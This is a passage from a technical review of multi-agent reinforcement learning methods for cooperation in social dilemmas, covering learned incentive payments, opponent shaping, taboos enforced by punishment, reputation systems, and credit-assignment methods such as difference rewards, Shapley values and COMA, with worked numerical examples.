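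The factor $\nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i$ is the effect of the recipient's new policy on the giver's return. It equals the average of $\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}\log\hat\pi^j(\hat a^j \mid \hat o^j)\,Q^i$, where $Q^i$ is the giver's expected extrinsic return after the agents' joint action. If the recipient's cleaning tends to come before good harvests for the giver, this factor points towards more cleaning. When a payment moves the recipient in a direction that raises the giver's return, the product is positive and the payment grows.

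### A picker and a cleaner

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Agent A always picks apples. Agent B decides at the start of each episode whether to pick apples or clean the river. If B picks, the river stays dirty and each agent gets 2 apples. If B cleans, A gets 20 apples and B gets none.

B gives up 2 apples by cleaning, so cleaning becomes worthwhile for B once A pays more than 2 points. A gains 18 apples when B cleans, so any payment between 2 and 18 points leaves both better off. With a payment of 5, B ends up with 5 instead of 2, and A with 15 instead of 2. If it takes ten successful cleaning moves to clean the river, A has to pay more than 0.2 points per move to make cleaning worthwhile for B.

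Now let B clean with probability $p$, and let $m$ be the payment. B's expected reward is $pm + 2(1-p)$, so one learning step changes $p$ to $\hat p = p + \beta(m-2)$. A then expects $20\hat p + 2(1-\hat p) = 2 + 18\hat p$ apples, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dJ^A}{dm} = \frac{d\hat p}{dm} \times \frac{dJ^A}{d\hat p} = \beta \times 18.$$

The result is positive even when $m$ is below 2. Such a payment is too small to make B clean more, but it slows B's drift away from cleaning, and A's incentive function can learn from that. An agent choosing payments by trial and error would see only a loss from any payment below 2.

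The cost is harder to handle. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.001 and B currently cleans half the time. Raising the payment by 1 then costs A 0.5 points on average in this episode and brings it 0.018 more apples in the next. At full cost ($\alpha = 1$), A would therefore learn to pay less, even though steady cleaning at a payment of 5 would leave it 13 points better off in every episode. The rise in $p$ would last and would repay the 0.5 points after about 40 episodes, but the formula counts only the effect of one update. The payment grows here only if $\alpha$ is below 0.036.

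Yang and colleagues report the same difficulty. The cost term pushes payments towards zero from the start of training, before the agents have learned what payments achieve, and with a large $\alpha$ they never pay. With $\alpha = 0$, they may make payments that achieve nothing. Values of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well. At 0.0001, a payment of 2 points costs the giver's incentive function only 0.0002, so paying is closer to creating new reward for the recipient than to handing over one's own. The giver's policy also learns from a reward that excludes this cost. Yang and colleagues defend this by arguing that the policy does not decide the payments.

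### Scores in three games

In the prisoner's dilemma used by Yang and colleagues, each player receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the other player −3. Defecting always gains a player exactly 1, so a player moves towards cooperation when the other pays it over 1 more for cooperating than for defecting. Each player loses 2 when the other defects, so paying less than 2 to secure the other's cooperation is worthwhile. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation, but neither the proof nor their experiment includes the cost of paying.

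They also designed a game called Escape Room. An agent gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while a set number of others pull a lever. An agent loses 1 point for moving to the lever. With two agents, one of whom must pull the lever, the best group score is therefore 10 − 1 = 9.

| Game | Agents | Best group score | Group score with LIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | −2 per round | Near −2 |
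| Escape Room, one at the lever | 2 | 9 | Near 9 |
| Escape Room, two at the lever | 3 | 8 | Near 8 |
| Escape Room, three at the lever | 5 | 17 | Converged to the best score |
| Cleanup, 7×7 and 10×10 maps | 2 | Estimated by training one central controller on the joint reward | Close to the controller's |

Ordinary agents in Escape Room either stayed put or rushed to the door, and their group scores were negative. Agents with an added action for giving rewards sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely over 20 runs.

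One version of Escape Room gave the agents fixed roles, so that only the first could win the 10 points and only the second could pull the lever. The second agent could have scored 0 by staying still, but its average score was below 0 even after counting the payments it received. Early payments had taught it to pull the lever, and as it explored less and less, it kept pulling even when the payment no longer made up for the points it lost by doing so. A payer can therefore profit by underpaying a recipient that keeps acting on what it learned earlier. Recipients cannot refuse a payment, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from using incentives to exploit others.

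Actions in these two games have no late effect on a shared stock, so Cleanup is the relevant test. Yang and colleagues used a much easier version than the standard one, with two agents instead of five, 50 steps instead of 1,000, and a view of the whole map for each agent. They also removed the fining beam. In five runs, LIO agents collected significantly more apples than ordinary agents, agents with a "give a reward" action, and inequity-averse agents. One LIO agent cleaned while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Ordinary agents also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

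Two of these comparisons favour LIO. Agents that paid by an ordinary action bore the full cost of each payment. The inequity-averse agents had a guilt weight of 0.05 and no envy. With the published trace decay of 0.95, the guilt over one apple totals at most about 0.73 points, so eating it still gave the agent a net gain.

### Whose delay gets shorter?

For the recipient, the delay almost disappears, because the payment arrives on the same step as the cleaning.

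The giver still has to learn that cleaning leads to apples. It can learn this only through the chain-rule factor $\nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i$, which Yang and colleagues estimate by weighting each of the recipient's actions by the total discounted extrinsic reward the giver collects afterwards. An ordinary agent uses the same noisy estimate for its own actions. With a discount factor of 0.99 and only 50 steps, even the last reward keeps 61% of its weight, but delays in the standard Cleanup can be far longer.

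There is some direct evidence that the picker learned to pay for cleaning itself. Yang and colleagues periodically paired it with scripted partners, one of which cleaned waste while another fired the cleaning beam and missed. At several points up to episode 35,000, the picker paid significantly more for successful cleaning. If it had been paying partners just for standing near the river, it would have paid both the same. After 40,000 episodes the picker paid for misses as well, possibly because its real partner had stopped missing and it no longer needed to tell hits from misses. The test is still better than most of the evidence on inequity aversion or evolved rewards, because it measures what triggers the extra reward and not just how many apples the group eats.

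Harvest would be a harder case. In the earlier example of the stripped site, the player who strips it gains only 0.02 points after discounting, while each of the other four loses about 0.98. A payment slightly above 0.02 would make restraint worthwhile and still leave the payer much better off, but the payer would first have to notice its loss amid the random variation in its harvest. LIO agents also cannot fine one another, so they would have to reward every action except taking the apple, on every step while the apple remains.

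### What a giver has to know

To differentiate through a recipient's update, the giver needs the recipient's learning rule, policy parameters, observations, actions and rewards. Yang and colleagues also tested a version in which each agent estimates the others' parameters from their behaviour. It solved Escape Room with two and three agents, but more slowly, and it still used the others' observations and individual rewards.

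Each giver's work grows in proportion to the number of recipients. If every agent pays every other, there are 2 giver-recipient pairs with two agents, 20 with five and 380 with twenty. Credit assignment across agents also gets harder, because each giver must judge all the recipients by its own return alone.

Larger groups also recreate the original dilemma. Suppose ten pickers share the 18 extra apples from the earlier example. Each gains 1.8, so none would profit from covering the cleaner's 2 points alone, and each would rather the others paid. A cost weight of 0.0001 makes payments almost free, which hides this problem.

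Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found another weakness in LIO when they multiplied or shifted all rewards during training without changing which choices were selfish. LIO withstood this in a four-player coin-collecting game, but cooperation fell significantly in the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player coin game and a twelve-player Harvest. One schedule multiplies rewards by up to 5, which raises the temptation to defect in the prisoner's dilemma from 1 to as much as 5, above the maximum payment of 3 that Yang and colleagues had allowed.

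DRIVE calculates payments instead of learning them. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported reward. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts its own reply from its reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and its victim, so the defector gets −3 and the victim gets 0. The swap works at any scale of reward, and in the experiments DRIVE maintained cooperation through most of the changes to the rewards.

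DRIVE does not need agents to discover a long-term benefit, which Altmann and colleagues present as a deliberate choice, but its signal is cruder as a result. If an agent eats an apple beside a neighbour that averages 0.1 points per step, the exchange leaves the eater with 0.1 and gives the neighbour 0.9, whether the apple was one of many or the last in its patch. The method also depends on honest reports, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false ones could undermine cooperation.

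### Shaping how others learn

LIO is an opponent-shaping method, in which an agent tries to influence what others learn. The best-known early method of this kind, LOLA, was introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) and uses no payments. An ordinary agent increases its expected return $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ against the opponent's current policy. A LOLA agent increases $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$, its return after the opponent has taken one learning step, and accounts for how its own policy affects $\Delta\theta^2$. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mostly cooperating if the other agent had cooperated and defecting if it had defected. An opponent that learns against such a policy gets a higher return by cooperating. But LOLA has to differentiate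 through the opponent's gradient, which requires second derivatives and the opponent's parameters or an estimate of them. It also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which *COLA* (2022) points out is false when two LOLA agents meet.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for those derivatives by joining several episodes of the game into one long episode and counting the agent's rewards over all of it. The opponent, a "naive" learner, updates its policy after each short episode. The learning-aware agent keeps one policy throughout the long episode and remembers everything since its start. The opponent's learning is therefore part of the agent's environment. If defecting in one short episode teaches the opponent to defect in later ones, the agent's later rewards fall, and the agent can learn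 this from experience with an ordinary policy gradient.

One complication is that the naive learner plays $B$ copies of the game in parallel and learns from all of them at once. An action in copy $b$ therefore affects the opponent's later behaviour in every copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the correct credit for the action is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{\text{rest of this episode}} r^{b} \;+\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\;\sum_{\text{later episodes}} r^{b'}.$$

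The left-hand sum covers what the action does in its own game before the opponent updates, and the right-hand sum covers what happens in all the copies afterwards. An earlier method, M-FOS, omits the $1/B$ in front of the current episode. With 64 copies, as in one of the experiments, M-FOS gives the current episode 64 times too much weight, which masks the effect on the opponent's learning.

A learning-aware agent trained only against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma learned to extort them by steering them into cooperating while it often defected. When two such extortionists were trained against each other, they became cooperative. But a group of only learning-aware agents from the start kept defecting, because no agent's policy visibly changed from one short episode to the next. Cooperation emerged reliably when the training group included both naive and learning-aware agents. In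 the experiments with neural networks, three quarters of the opponents were naive.

Meulemans and colleagues then moved to CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 5×4 grid with episodes of 64 steps. Players clean by walking over dirt and can freeze each other for 5 steps. In the mixed group, each long episode consisted of five short ones, so an agent summed undiscounted rewards over 320 steps. Over five runs, learning-aware agents earned more with one another than agents trained with M-FOS or with a version that ignored the parallel copies. They also divided the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often. Naive agents paired with learning-aware ones did more than their share of the cleaning, but they earned more than naive agents paired with agents trained by the other methods.

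This is an improvement in temporal credit assignment, since the agents learn from extrinsic reward alone and the method changes only which later rewards count towards an action. However, the agents learn to foresee other agents' reactions, not damage to a resource. The game resets after every short episode, so no damage carries over. Within an episode the delay is small. Apples stop growing when there are three patches of dirt, and removing one patch immediately raises the chance of a new apple at each step from zero to a third.

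### Work from 2026

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) dropped the separate naive learners. Their agents have a memory of the current episode and play half their games against one another and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen rules for when to cooperate. An agent isn't told who it is facing, so it has to infer this from the opponent's moves and adapt within the episode. This adaptation makes it open to extortion, as a naive learner is. When two such agents try to extort each other, training pushes both towards cooperation.

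Both ordinary actor-critic agents and agents with a learned model of the game came to cooperate this way. When Weis and colleagues removed the random opponents or revealed each opponent's identity at the start, the agents ended up defecting. The experiments covered only the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 100 rounds per episode.

A formula called Advantage Alignment may suit larger groups better. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents it, agent $i$ scores the agents' joint action at step $t$ by

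$$A_t^i + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \neq i} \Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k^i\Big) A_t^j,$$

where $A_t^i$ is the advantage for agent $i$, meaning how much better the action is for it than it expected, and $\beta$ now sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets is positive if agent $i$ has recently done better than expected. In that case the agent favours actions that help the others, and after a bad spell it favours actions that hurt them, much like tit-for-tat. The formula needs no second derivatives and works with more than two agents. It does need good advantage estimates for every agent, so if the critics have not learned that a bare patch is worth little, the late harm is missing from the score here too.

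## A taboo that replaces a delayed harm with an immediate penalty

An agent that rewards others for their restraint must first notice that their restraint helps it. With the right rule, a group can benefit from restraint without its members noticing that it helps. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Latin American communities that add a handful of ash when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. The cooks can generally explain the practice only as tradition.

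The researchers built a game to test whether a rule of this kind can help learning agents avoid a harm whose cause they can't find. The final journal version of the paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), adds tests of individual agents but omits the 2020 preprint's experiments on delay and group size.

### The poisonous berry

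In each episode, eight agents forage in a small two-dimensional world for 1,000 steps. The eight are a random sample from a population of 12 agents that each learn separately. Berries come in 24 colours and give 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats one, every further berry it eats gives only 1 point. Berries grow back so quickly that the agents hardly compete for them.

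An agent can't see that it has been poisoned. In Harvest, a critic can learn that a bare patch has little value, but here the only clue is the colour of a berry eaten long before. The agents also learn from segments of 100 steps, so the harm always begins after the segment in which the agent ate the berry. That harm can discourage eating the berry only through the value estimate, which would have to depend on a memory of having eaten something pink.

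Avoiding the poison is nevertheless in the agent's own interest. Suppose that an agent eats one berry every five steps and that the poison lasts until the episode ends. Eating a pink berry at the start then reduces the reward from each of 180 later berries by 3 points, a loss of 540 points. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the loss is still worth about 22 points, compared with the 4 points gained from the berry. An agent that understood all the consequences would therefore leave the berry alone, although it would still have taken the apple in the earlier example of the stripped site. An agent that keeps eating pink berries has thus failed to connect them with the later loss.

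The connection is hard to find partly because only the first pink berry is harmful. Under the same assumptions, an agent that ignores colour eats about eight pink berries per episode, so most of the pink berries it eats are no worse for it than berries of any other colour.

Without a rule, the agents did not learn to avoid the poison. The time they spent poisoned did not decrease over training.

### A mark that only others can see

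In the version with a taboo, an agent that eats a pink berry immediately changes colour in the other agents' view. It can't see this mark itself. Every agent has a punishing beam, and the payoffs from a hit depend on whether the target has a mark:

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Effect on the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The first agent to hit a marked agent earns a reward worth nearly four berries. The hit removes the mark, so an agent receives one penalty for each violation that others catch.

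If the punishment comes ten steps after the agent eats the berry, the 35-point loss is about 32 after discounting. In the illustration above, the loss from the poison was about 22, so the two are roughly similar. The punishment is easier to learn from because it is a single large drop soon after the act, whereas the poison takes 3 points off each of many later berries. Even an agent that knew nothing about the poison would lose on average by eating a pink berry if the chance of punishment were above about one in eight, so it can avoid the harm without learning what causes it.

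### Punishing comes before compliance

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions: no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a taboo on both that berry and a harmless one. They trained 15 separate populations in each of the two taboo conditions.

The agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents, since both sides lose points from such a hit. They then became better at hitting marked agents, and successful punishments rose steeply. The agents started eating fewer taboo berries only after that, which left fewer marked agents to punish. Compliance has to come later because an agent can't learn from a penalty that other agents aren't yet skilled enough to deliver. A punisher has to recognise a marked agent, get within range and aim, all with basic movements such as turning and stepping forward.

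After this initial learning, groups with either set of taboos earned more than groups without taboos, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. The illustration suggests this is because a hit on a marked agent loses the group 20 points, while eating a pink berry early can lose the eater hundreds.

More surprisingly, the extra taboo on a harmless berry helped. Köster and colleagues call it a "silly rule" because it makes agents give up good food and spend points enforcing the ban. Early in training, agents with two taboos broke them more often and were punished more than agents with only one. They then learned faster to avoid the poisonous berry, and late in training they ate fewer taboo berries in total.

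Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so a second taboo gives agents more chances to learn enforcement. Agents must learn to avoid each taboo berry separately, but they learn this faster when their neighbours punish reliably.

The gain in total points was temporary. The researchers divided training into ten periods and found that groups with the extra taboo earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). The first two results remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. The preprint reports the same statistics but numbers the periods inconsistently, starting with the third, which still places the gain in the middle of training.

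The preprint describes another benefit of the extra taboo. Some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into hitting unmarked agents, and each hit lost the group 55 points. Populations with two taboos did not relapse. Köster and colleagues leave open whether the extra practice caused this stability.

If practice in punishing is what matters, populations that punish more at the start should spend less time poisoned later. In the journal article, the correlation between early punishment and later time spent poisoned was −0.79 with one taboo (p = 0.0004). With two taboos it was −0.39, which could easily be chance with 15 populations (p = 0.15). The researchers point out that such correlations may be confounded because all the agents react to one another. For example, a population that learns quickly might become good at both punishing and avoiding poison.

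### Alone in a room with a pink berry

To find out what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues copied them at 20 points in training and placed each copy in an otherwise empty room with one berry or one marked agent. The copy had 30 steps to eat the berry or hit the marked agent, and it did not learn during the test.

Agents trained with a taboo on pink berries avoided them in the empty room, where nobody could punish them, while agents trained without taboos did not. Agents trained with the extra taboo avoided the poisonous berry more strongly than those with one taboo, and were quicker to hit a marked agent. They also avoided the harmless taboo berry.

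This is a more direct test than any in the studies of guilt, envy or evolved rewards, because it removes the other agents and leaves only what the agent has learned. It shows that compliance doesn't depend on a punisher being in view. However, it can't show that the agent has learned anything about poison, since an agent that had learned only to predict punishment would behave the same way. Agents also avoided the harmless berry, which supports this simpler explanation because punishment was the only reason to avoid it.

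Researchers could separate the two kinds of knowledge by switching off the marks after training and letting the agents continue to learn. If the agents went back to the harmless berry but stayed away from the pink one, they would have learned something about the poison itself. This is possible, because a usually healthy agent can more easily notice what a pink berry does than one that is poisoned most of the time.

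Another useful test, which none of the three conditions includes, would be to deliver the punishment itself 100 steps late, as Hughes and colleagues did with guilt and envy. The evidence that timing matters is the failure without a taboo and the order of learning. But a taboo adds an extra loss as well as an earlier one, so this evidence does not fully separate the two effects.

### Longer delays, more colours and larger groups

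In the preprint, Köster and colleagues changed the game in three ways. For each setting they measured how much more a group earned with two taboos than with one during the middle of training. They then tested whether this advantage varied with the setting:

| What varied | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the poison works | 50, 75, 100, 125 and 150 steps | F(4,60) = 4.36, p = 0.004 |
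| Number of berry colours | 16, 20, 24 and 28 | F(3,52) = 2.98, p = 0.04 |
| Agents per episode | 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 | F(4,58) = 3.14, p = 0.02 |

The researchers expected a larger advantage when the poison was harder to identify, and in larger groups, where agents see more violations and travel shorter distances to punish them. The advantage did tend to be larger in those settings, but it did not rise steadily. In the group-size experiment, it was largest with eight agents, the standard number.

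The F statistics show that the advantage differed between settings, but not that it increased with difficulty. Using the middle of training may also have favoured the standard game, since the researchers chose that period because the extra taboo had helped then. In a group that learned more slowly or quickly, the benefit could have come at another time.

These experiments measure only what the harmless taboo adds to the useful one, so they don't show whether taboos become more useful as harm becomes more delayed. To test that, researchers would have to compare the useful taboo with no taboo at each delay. They would also have to account for poison doing less harm when it takes effect later, because less of the episode remains.

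### What the designers supplied

The poison harms only the agent that eats it. Köster and colleagues state in the journal article that the game has no common-pool resource problem, so it tests delay separately from the conflict of interest in Harvest and Cleanup. In Harvest, a fine of 35 points for taking the last apple in a patch would make the penalty immediate, but it would also make restraint the better choice for agents that would otherwise gain by taking the apple, so an improvement could come from either change.

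The designers also did the credit assignment themselves. They knew which berry was poisonous and programmed the game to mark agents that ate it. The preprint acknowledges that the norm contains the causal information, so agents need only follow it. Both versions compare this setup to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the law and private citizens enforced it.

Punishment would teach agents a wrong rule just as well. Agents punished violations of the harmless taboo and learned to obey it, although it protected nobody. If the designers had marked only agents that ate a harmless berry, the same process would presumably have taught agents to avoid good food while they continued to poison themselves.

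Finally, the designers gave agents a 35-point reward for hitting a marked agent. Without it, agents would lose 20 points each time they punished and would have no reason to learn to do so. In the experiments on inequity aversion, envy gave agents that reason. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how such a motive could evolve. They suggest that if the game also marked agents that failed to punish a violation, agents would learn to punish that failure too, but the designers would have to add that rule as well.

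### Learning a rule from other agents' punishments

Agents can learn from experience what their group punishes instead of being given a rule. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster et al., 2021), every agent can see a public record of sanctions. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, the record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing as approval.

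Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would disapprove of what it sees another agent doing. A built-in motive then encourages the agent to punish as the group would. Agents need to know about one another's sanctions but not one another's rewards, which the methods based on guilt, envy and evolved reward networks all require.

At the start of training, agents punish one another more or less at random, so some behaviour happens to attract more punishment than the rest. The classifiers learn this difference, and the agents then punish that behaviour more, which widens the difference. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. In two collective action problems, groups of these agents developed norms that reduced free riding and raised the average return.

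The bandwagon can also settle on a norm that leaves the group worse off than another would have, which Vinitsky and colleagues treat as a realistic feature of their model. The classifier can spread a norm through a group, but it is trained on who was punished and has no data on what later happened to the resource, so some other process has to ensure that the norm is beneficial.

The method also relies on visible traces of past behaviour. In these games, agents change colour according to what they have recently done, so an observer can judge them without having seen the act. The colour partly serves the same purpose as the mark in the berry game, but the designers no longer decide which colour deserves punishment.

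### Driving rivals away

Agents in Harvest can fire a beam at each other, but they have neither a rule nor a built-in motive to punish. In the experiments by Perolat and colleagues, the harvest recovered once agents learned to shoot their competitors out of play. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents frequently exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

Being shot is weak evidence that an agent has overharvested. Agents learned to shoot rivals because a removed rival can't take the next apple, and this is equally true of a rival that harvests carefully.

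Exclusion also divides the harvest unequally when the map makes exclusion easy. On maps with walled regions that had only one entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region had denser apples. On maps with several entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn gained no such advantage.

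Perolat and colleagues also estimated the returns for agents that shoot and agents that don't. Late in training, an agent got a higher return by shooting whatever the others did, so self-interest leads everyone to shoot. But the average return was highest when seven players didn't shoot, so shooting had become a social dilemma of its own.

### Reputation in Harvest

Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, tries to replace exclusion with reputation. Ten agents play Harvest with a beam that temporarily removes its target. Each agent holds an opinion of every other, between −1 and 1, and updates it according to fixed rules:

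- If it sees another agent eat one of the last two apples in view, its opinion of that agent falls. If the other agent stands next to such an apple and leaves it, the opinion rises.
- If it sees no apples at all, its opinion of every agent in view falls.
- If it sees an agent fire at somebody with a reputation of zero or above, its opinion of the shooter falls.

Agents then gossip by averaging their opinions with those of others within a certain distance. Wu compared no gossip, gossip within five squares, and gossip across the whole group. An agent's reputation is the average of the others' opinions of it, smoothed over recent observations. The agent receives its reputation as a reward at every step, on top of its reward from apples. Each agent also sees the others in yellow or red, depending on its opinion of them.

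The baseline agents had no reputation. Their harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent, then fell to roughly 50 as they learned to strip the patches. With reputation, the harvest rose above 110 apples per agent, however far gossip spread. The baseline agents' average collection time fell from about step 480 to step 260, while agents with reputation harvested much later and removed one another from play less often. These figures are averages over ten runs.

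Wider gossip made the harvest more sustainable and directed more of the shots at agents with bad reputations. Gossip across the whole group gave the largest harvest but lowered equality. Wu suggests that an agent with a bad reputation then became a target for everyone and had little chance to recover. Local gossip kept most of the gain without lowering equality.

The signal is prompt, and unlike a guilt penalty it depends on the state of the apples. But it relies on the designer's knowledge of Harvest, because the rules already identify taking the last apples as harmful and the agents don't have to discover this. The rules can also penalize an agent that did no harm. An observer at the edge of a rich patch may see only two of its apples and condemn another agent for harmlessly taking one, and an agent that wanders into a bare area loses reputation for damage that others did.

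Reputation also changes the agents' objective greatly. An agent that collects 110 apples in 1,000 steps earns 0.11 points per step from eating, while its reputation can add or subtract up to 1 point per step. A reputation difference of 0.11 is therefore worth as much as the entire harvest. The same weighting helps explain Wu's results in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where agents with reputation cooperated in about 95% of rounds and those without it defected. Defecting in that game gains 1 point per round, but the gap between the best and worst reputation is worth 2.

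All three versions with reputation change both the rewards agents receive and the information they see, so comparing them with the baseline can't separate the two effects. Even the version without gossip uses the whole group's opinions to calculate each agent's reward. Testing agents that can see reputations but earn nothing from their own would show whether the information alone is enough.

Wu does not reward agents for shooting those with bad reputations, and compares such shots to altruistic punishment, in which the punisher accepts a loss for the good of others. The earlier results from Harvest suggest a less altruistic motive, because removing any rival leaves more apples for the shooter. The reputation rules make it safer to shoot a rival with a bad reputation. They also rely on agents reporting their opinions truthfully, and Wu notes that an agent could spread false assessments of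 its competitors.

In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn how to judge one another. One network combines the neighbours' opinions, another revises the result after direct experience with a partner, and the policy uses these opinions to choose actions. All three learn from the game's rewards, and an added training term pulls each agent's opinions towards the average of its neighbours' opinions. In groups of ten, shared standards and cooperation developed together.

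The games were simpler than Harvest, however. In one, a donor gives up some reward to give its partner a larger one. In the other, when an agent takes a coin of its partner's colour, the partner immediately loses 2 points. The partner can therefore judge the act by its own immediate reward. In Harvest, nobody loses anything yet when a neighbour takes the last apple in a patch, so agents would have to rely on late, noisy returns to learn that the act deserves a bad reputation. Those same returns make it hard for them to judge their own actions.

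## Dividing a team's final result among agents and moments

Fairness penalties, payments, taboos and reputation all add something to each agent's own reward. Other methods start from one result for the whole team, such as the number of apples everyone ate, and divide the credit for it among the agents. Researchers developed these methods for teams with a common goal, where nobody gains by defecting. Even in these teams, a shared reward produces lazy agents and credits agents for things their teammates did.

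### The result without one agent

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed the difference reward. An agent receives the group's result minus the result that the group would have obtained without that agent:

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(\varnothing, a_{-i}).$$

Here $G$ is the group's result, $a_i$ is what agent $i$ did, $a_{-i}$ is what the others did, and $\varnothing$ means that agent $i$ is absent or takes a fixed default action. The second term is a counterfactual baseline that stays the same whatever agent $i$ does, so when agent $i$ raises its difference reward $D_i$, it raises $G$ by the same amount.

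The subtraction also removes whatever the others would have earned anyway. In the earlier example of a map with 100 sites, random regrowth made the group's total vary by about 49 apples per episode. If a simulator can replay the episode without agent $i$ but with the same random draws, most of that variation cancels. If the comparison comes from a separate episode with independent draws, the variation grows to about 69 apples, because both totals are random.

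When agents can substitute for one another, the credits assigned by the difference reward may not add up to the group's result. Suppose a group of three gets 10 points if at least two of its members clean the river, and nothing otherwise. If exactly two clean, removing either of them reduces the result from 10 to 0, so each gets 10 points of credit, and the total is twice what the group earned. If all three clean, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each gets 0 even though all of them helped clean the river.

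The same thing happens with harm. Suppose five players share a patch of apples that survives if up to two of them overharvest. If three or more do, the patch dies and the group loses 25 apples. When exactly three overharvest, each is blamed for the full 25. When four or five do, the loss is the same and more players contributed to it, but none is blamed, because the patch would still have died if any one of them had held back.

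The zero correctly describes what one agent could have changed, but it gives a group that has collapsed no signal for recovering.

In this example, the signal fades quickly as overharvesting becomes the norm. If each of the other four players overharvests with probability $p$, the fifth player's choice decides the patch's fate only when exactly two of the four overharvest, which happens with probability $6p^2(1-p)^2$. The expected penalty for overharvesting is 9.4 apples when the others overharvest half the time, 1.2 when they do so 90% of the time, and 0.3 at 95%. If overharvesting brings the player one extra apple, the difference reward starts to favour it once the others do it more than about 91% of the time. The penalty would therefore be large while agents still act at random, but almost zero once they overharvest habitually.

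### Averaging over the order of arrival

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, removes this defect by considering every group that an agent might have joined. Imagine that the agents arrive one at a time, in random order, and that each gets credit for the change in the result when it arrives. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders:

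$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents, $S$ is the set of agents that have already arrived, and $v(S)$ is the result they would obtain by themselves. With three cleaners, the second to arrive always raises the result from 0 to 10. Each cleaner comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets $\frac{2}{6} \times 10 = \frac{10}{3}$.

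| Agents cleaning | Group's result | Difference reward for each cleaner | Shapley value for each cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |

The Shapley values always add up to the group's result, and agents that contribute in the same way get the same credit. In the patch example, the penalty would be 6.25 apples each if four agents overharvest and 5 apples each if five do. Both penalties exceed the one apple gained by overharvesting, so every player has a reason to stop even when stopping alone would not save the patch.

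However, the Shapley value can reward useless work. Once two agents are cleaning, the third adds nothing by joining them, so its difference reward is correctly 0. Its Shapley value is 3.33, which would lead it to leave the orchard and clean anyway. The difference reward is therefore a better guide to what an agent should do next, given what the others are doing, while the Shapley value is a better way to share responsibility for what they did together.

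The formula also takes a lot of computation because it needs a result for every possible subset of agents, which means 32 results for five agents and over a million for twenty. In Harvest, each result would take another episode of 1,000 steps with some players missing. Researchers can sample a few orders of arrival instead of using all of them, or train a network to predict the results, but then the accuracy of the credit depends on the sample or the network.

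### Credit from a learned value

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, avoids replaying episodes. During training, a central critic sees the state of the game and everyone's actions, and learns to predict the team's discounted return $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$. COMA then credits agent $i$ with

$$A_i = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i})\big).$$

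The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages the predicted return over agent $i$'s possible actions, weighting each action by its probability under the policy $\pi_i$ given the agent's observed history $h_i$.

In the cleaning example, suppose that one other agent is cleaning and that agent $i$ cleans with probability 0.6. The baseline is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, so cleaning gets a credit of 4 and staying away gets −6. If both others are cleaning, every term is 10 and agent $i$ gets 0 whatever it does. Like the difference reward, COMA therefore gives no credit for redundant acts. Its credit is a difference between two predictions by the critic, so it penalizes an agent for stripping a patch only if the critic has already learned that bare patches lower the team's later return.

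Value decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, give each agent a value estimate of its own and train the sum of these estimates to match the team's return:

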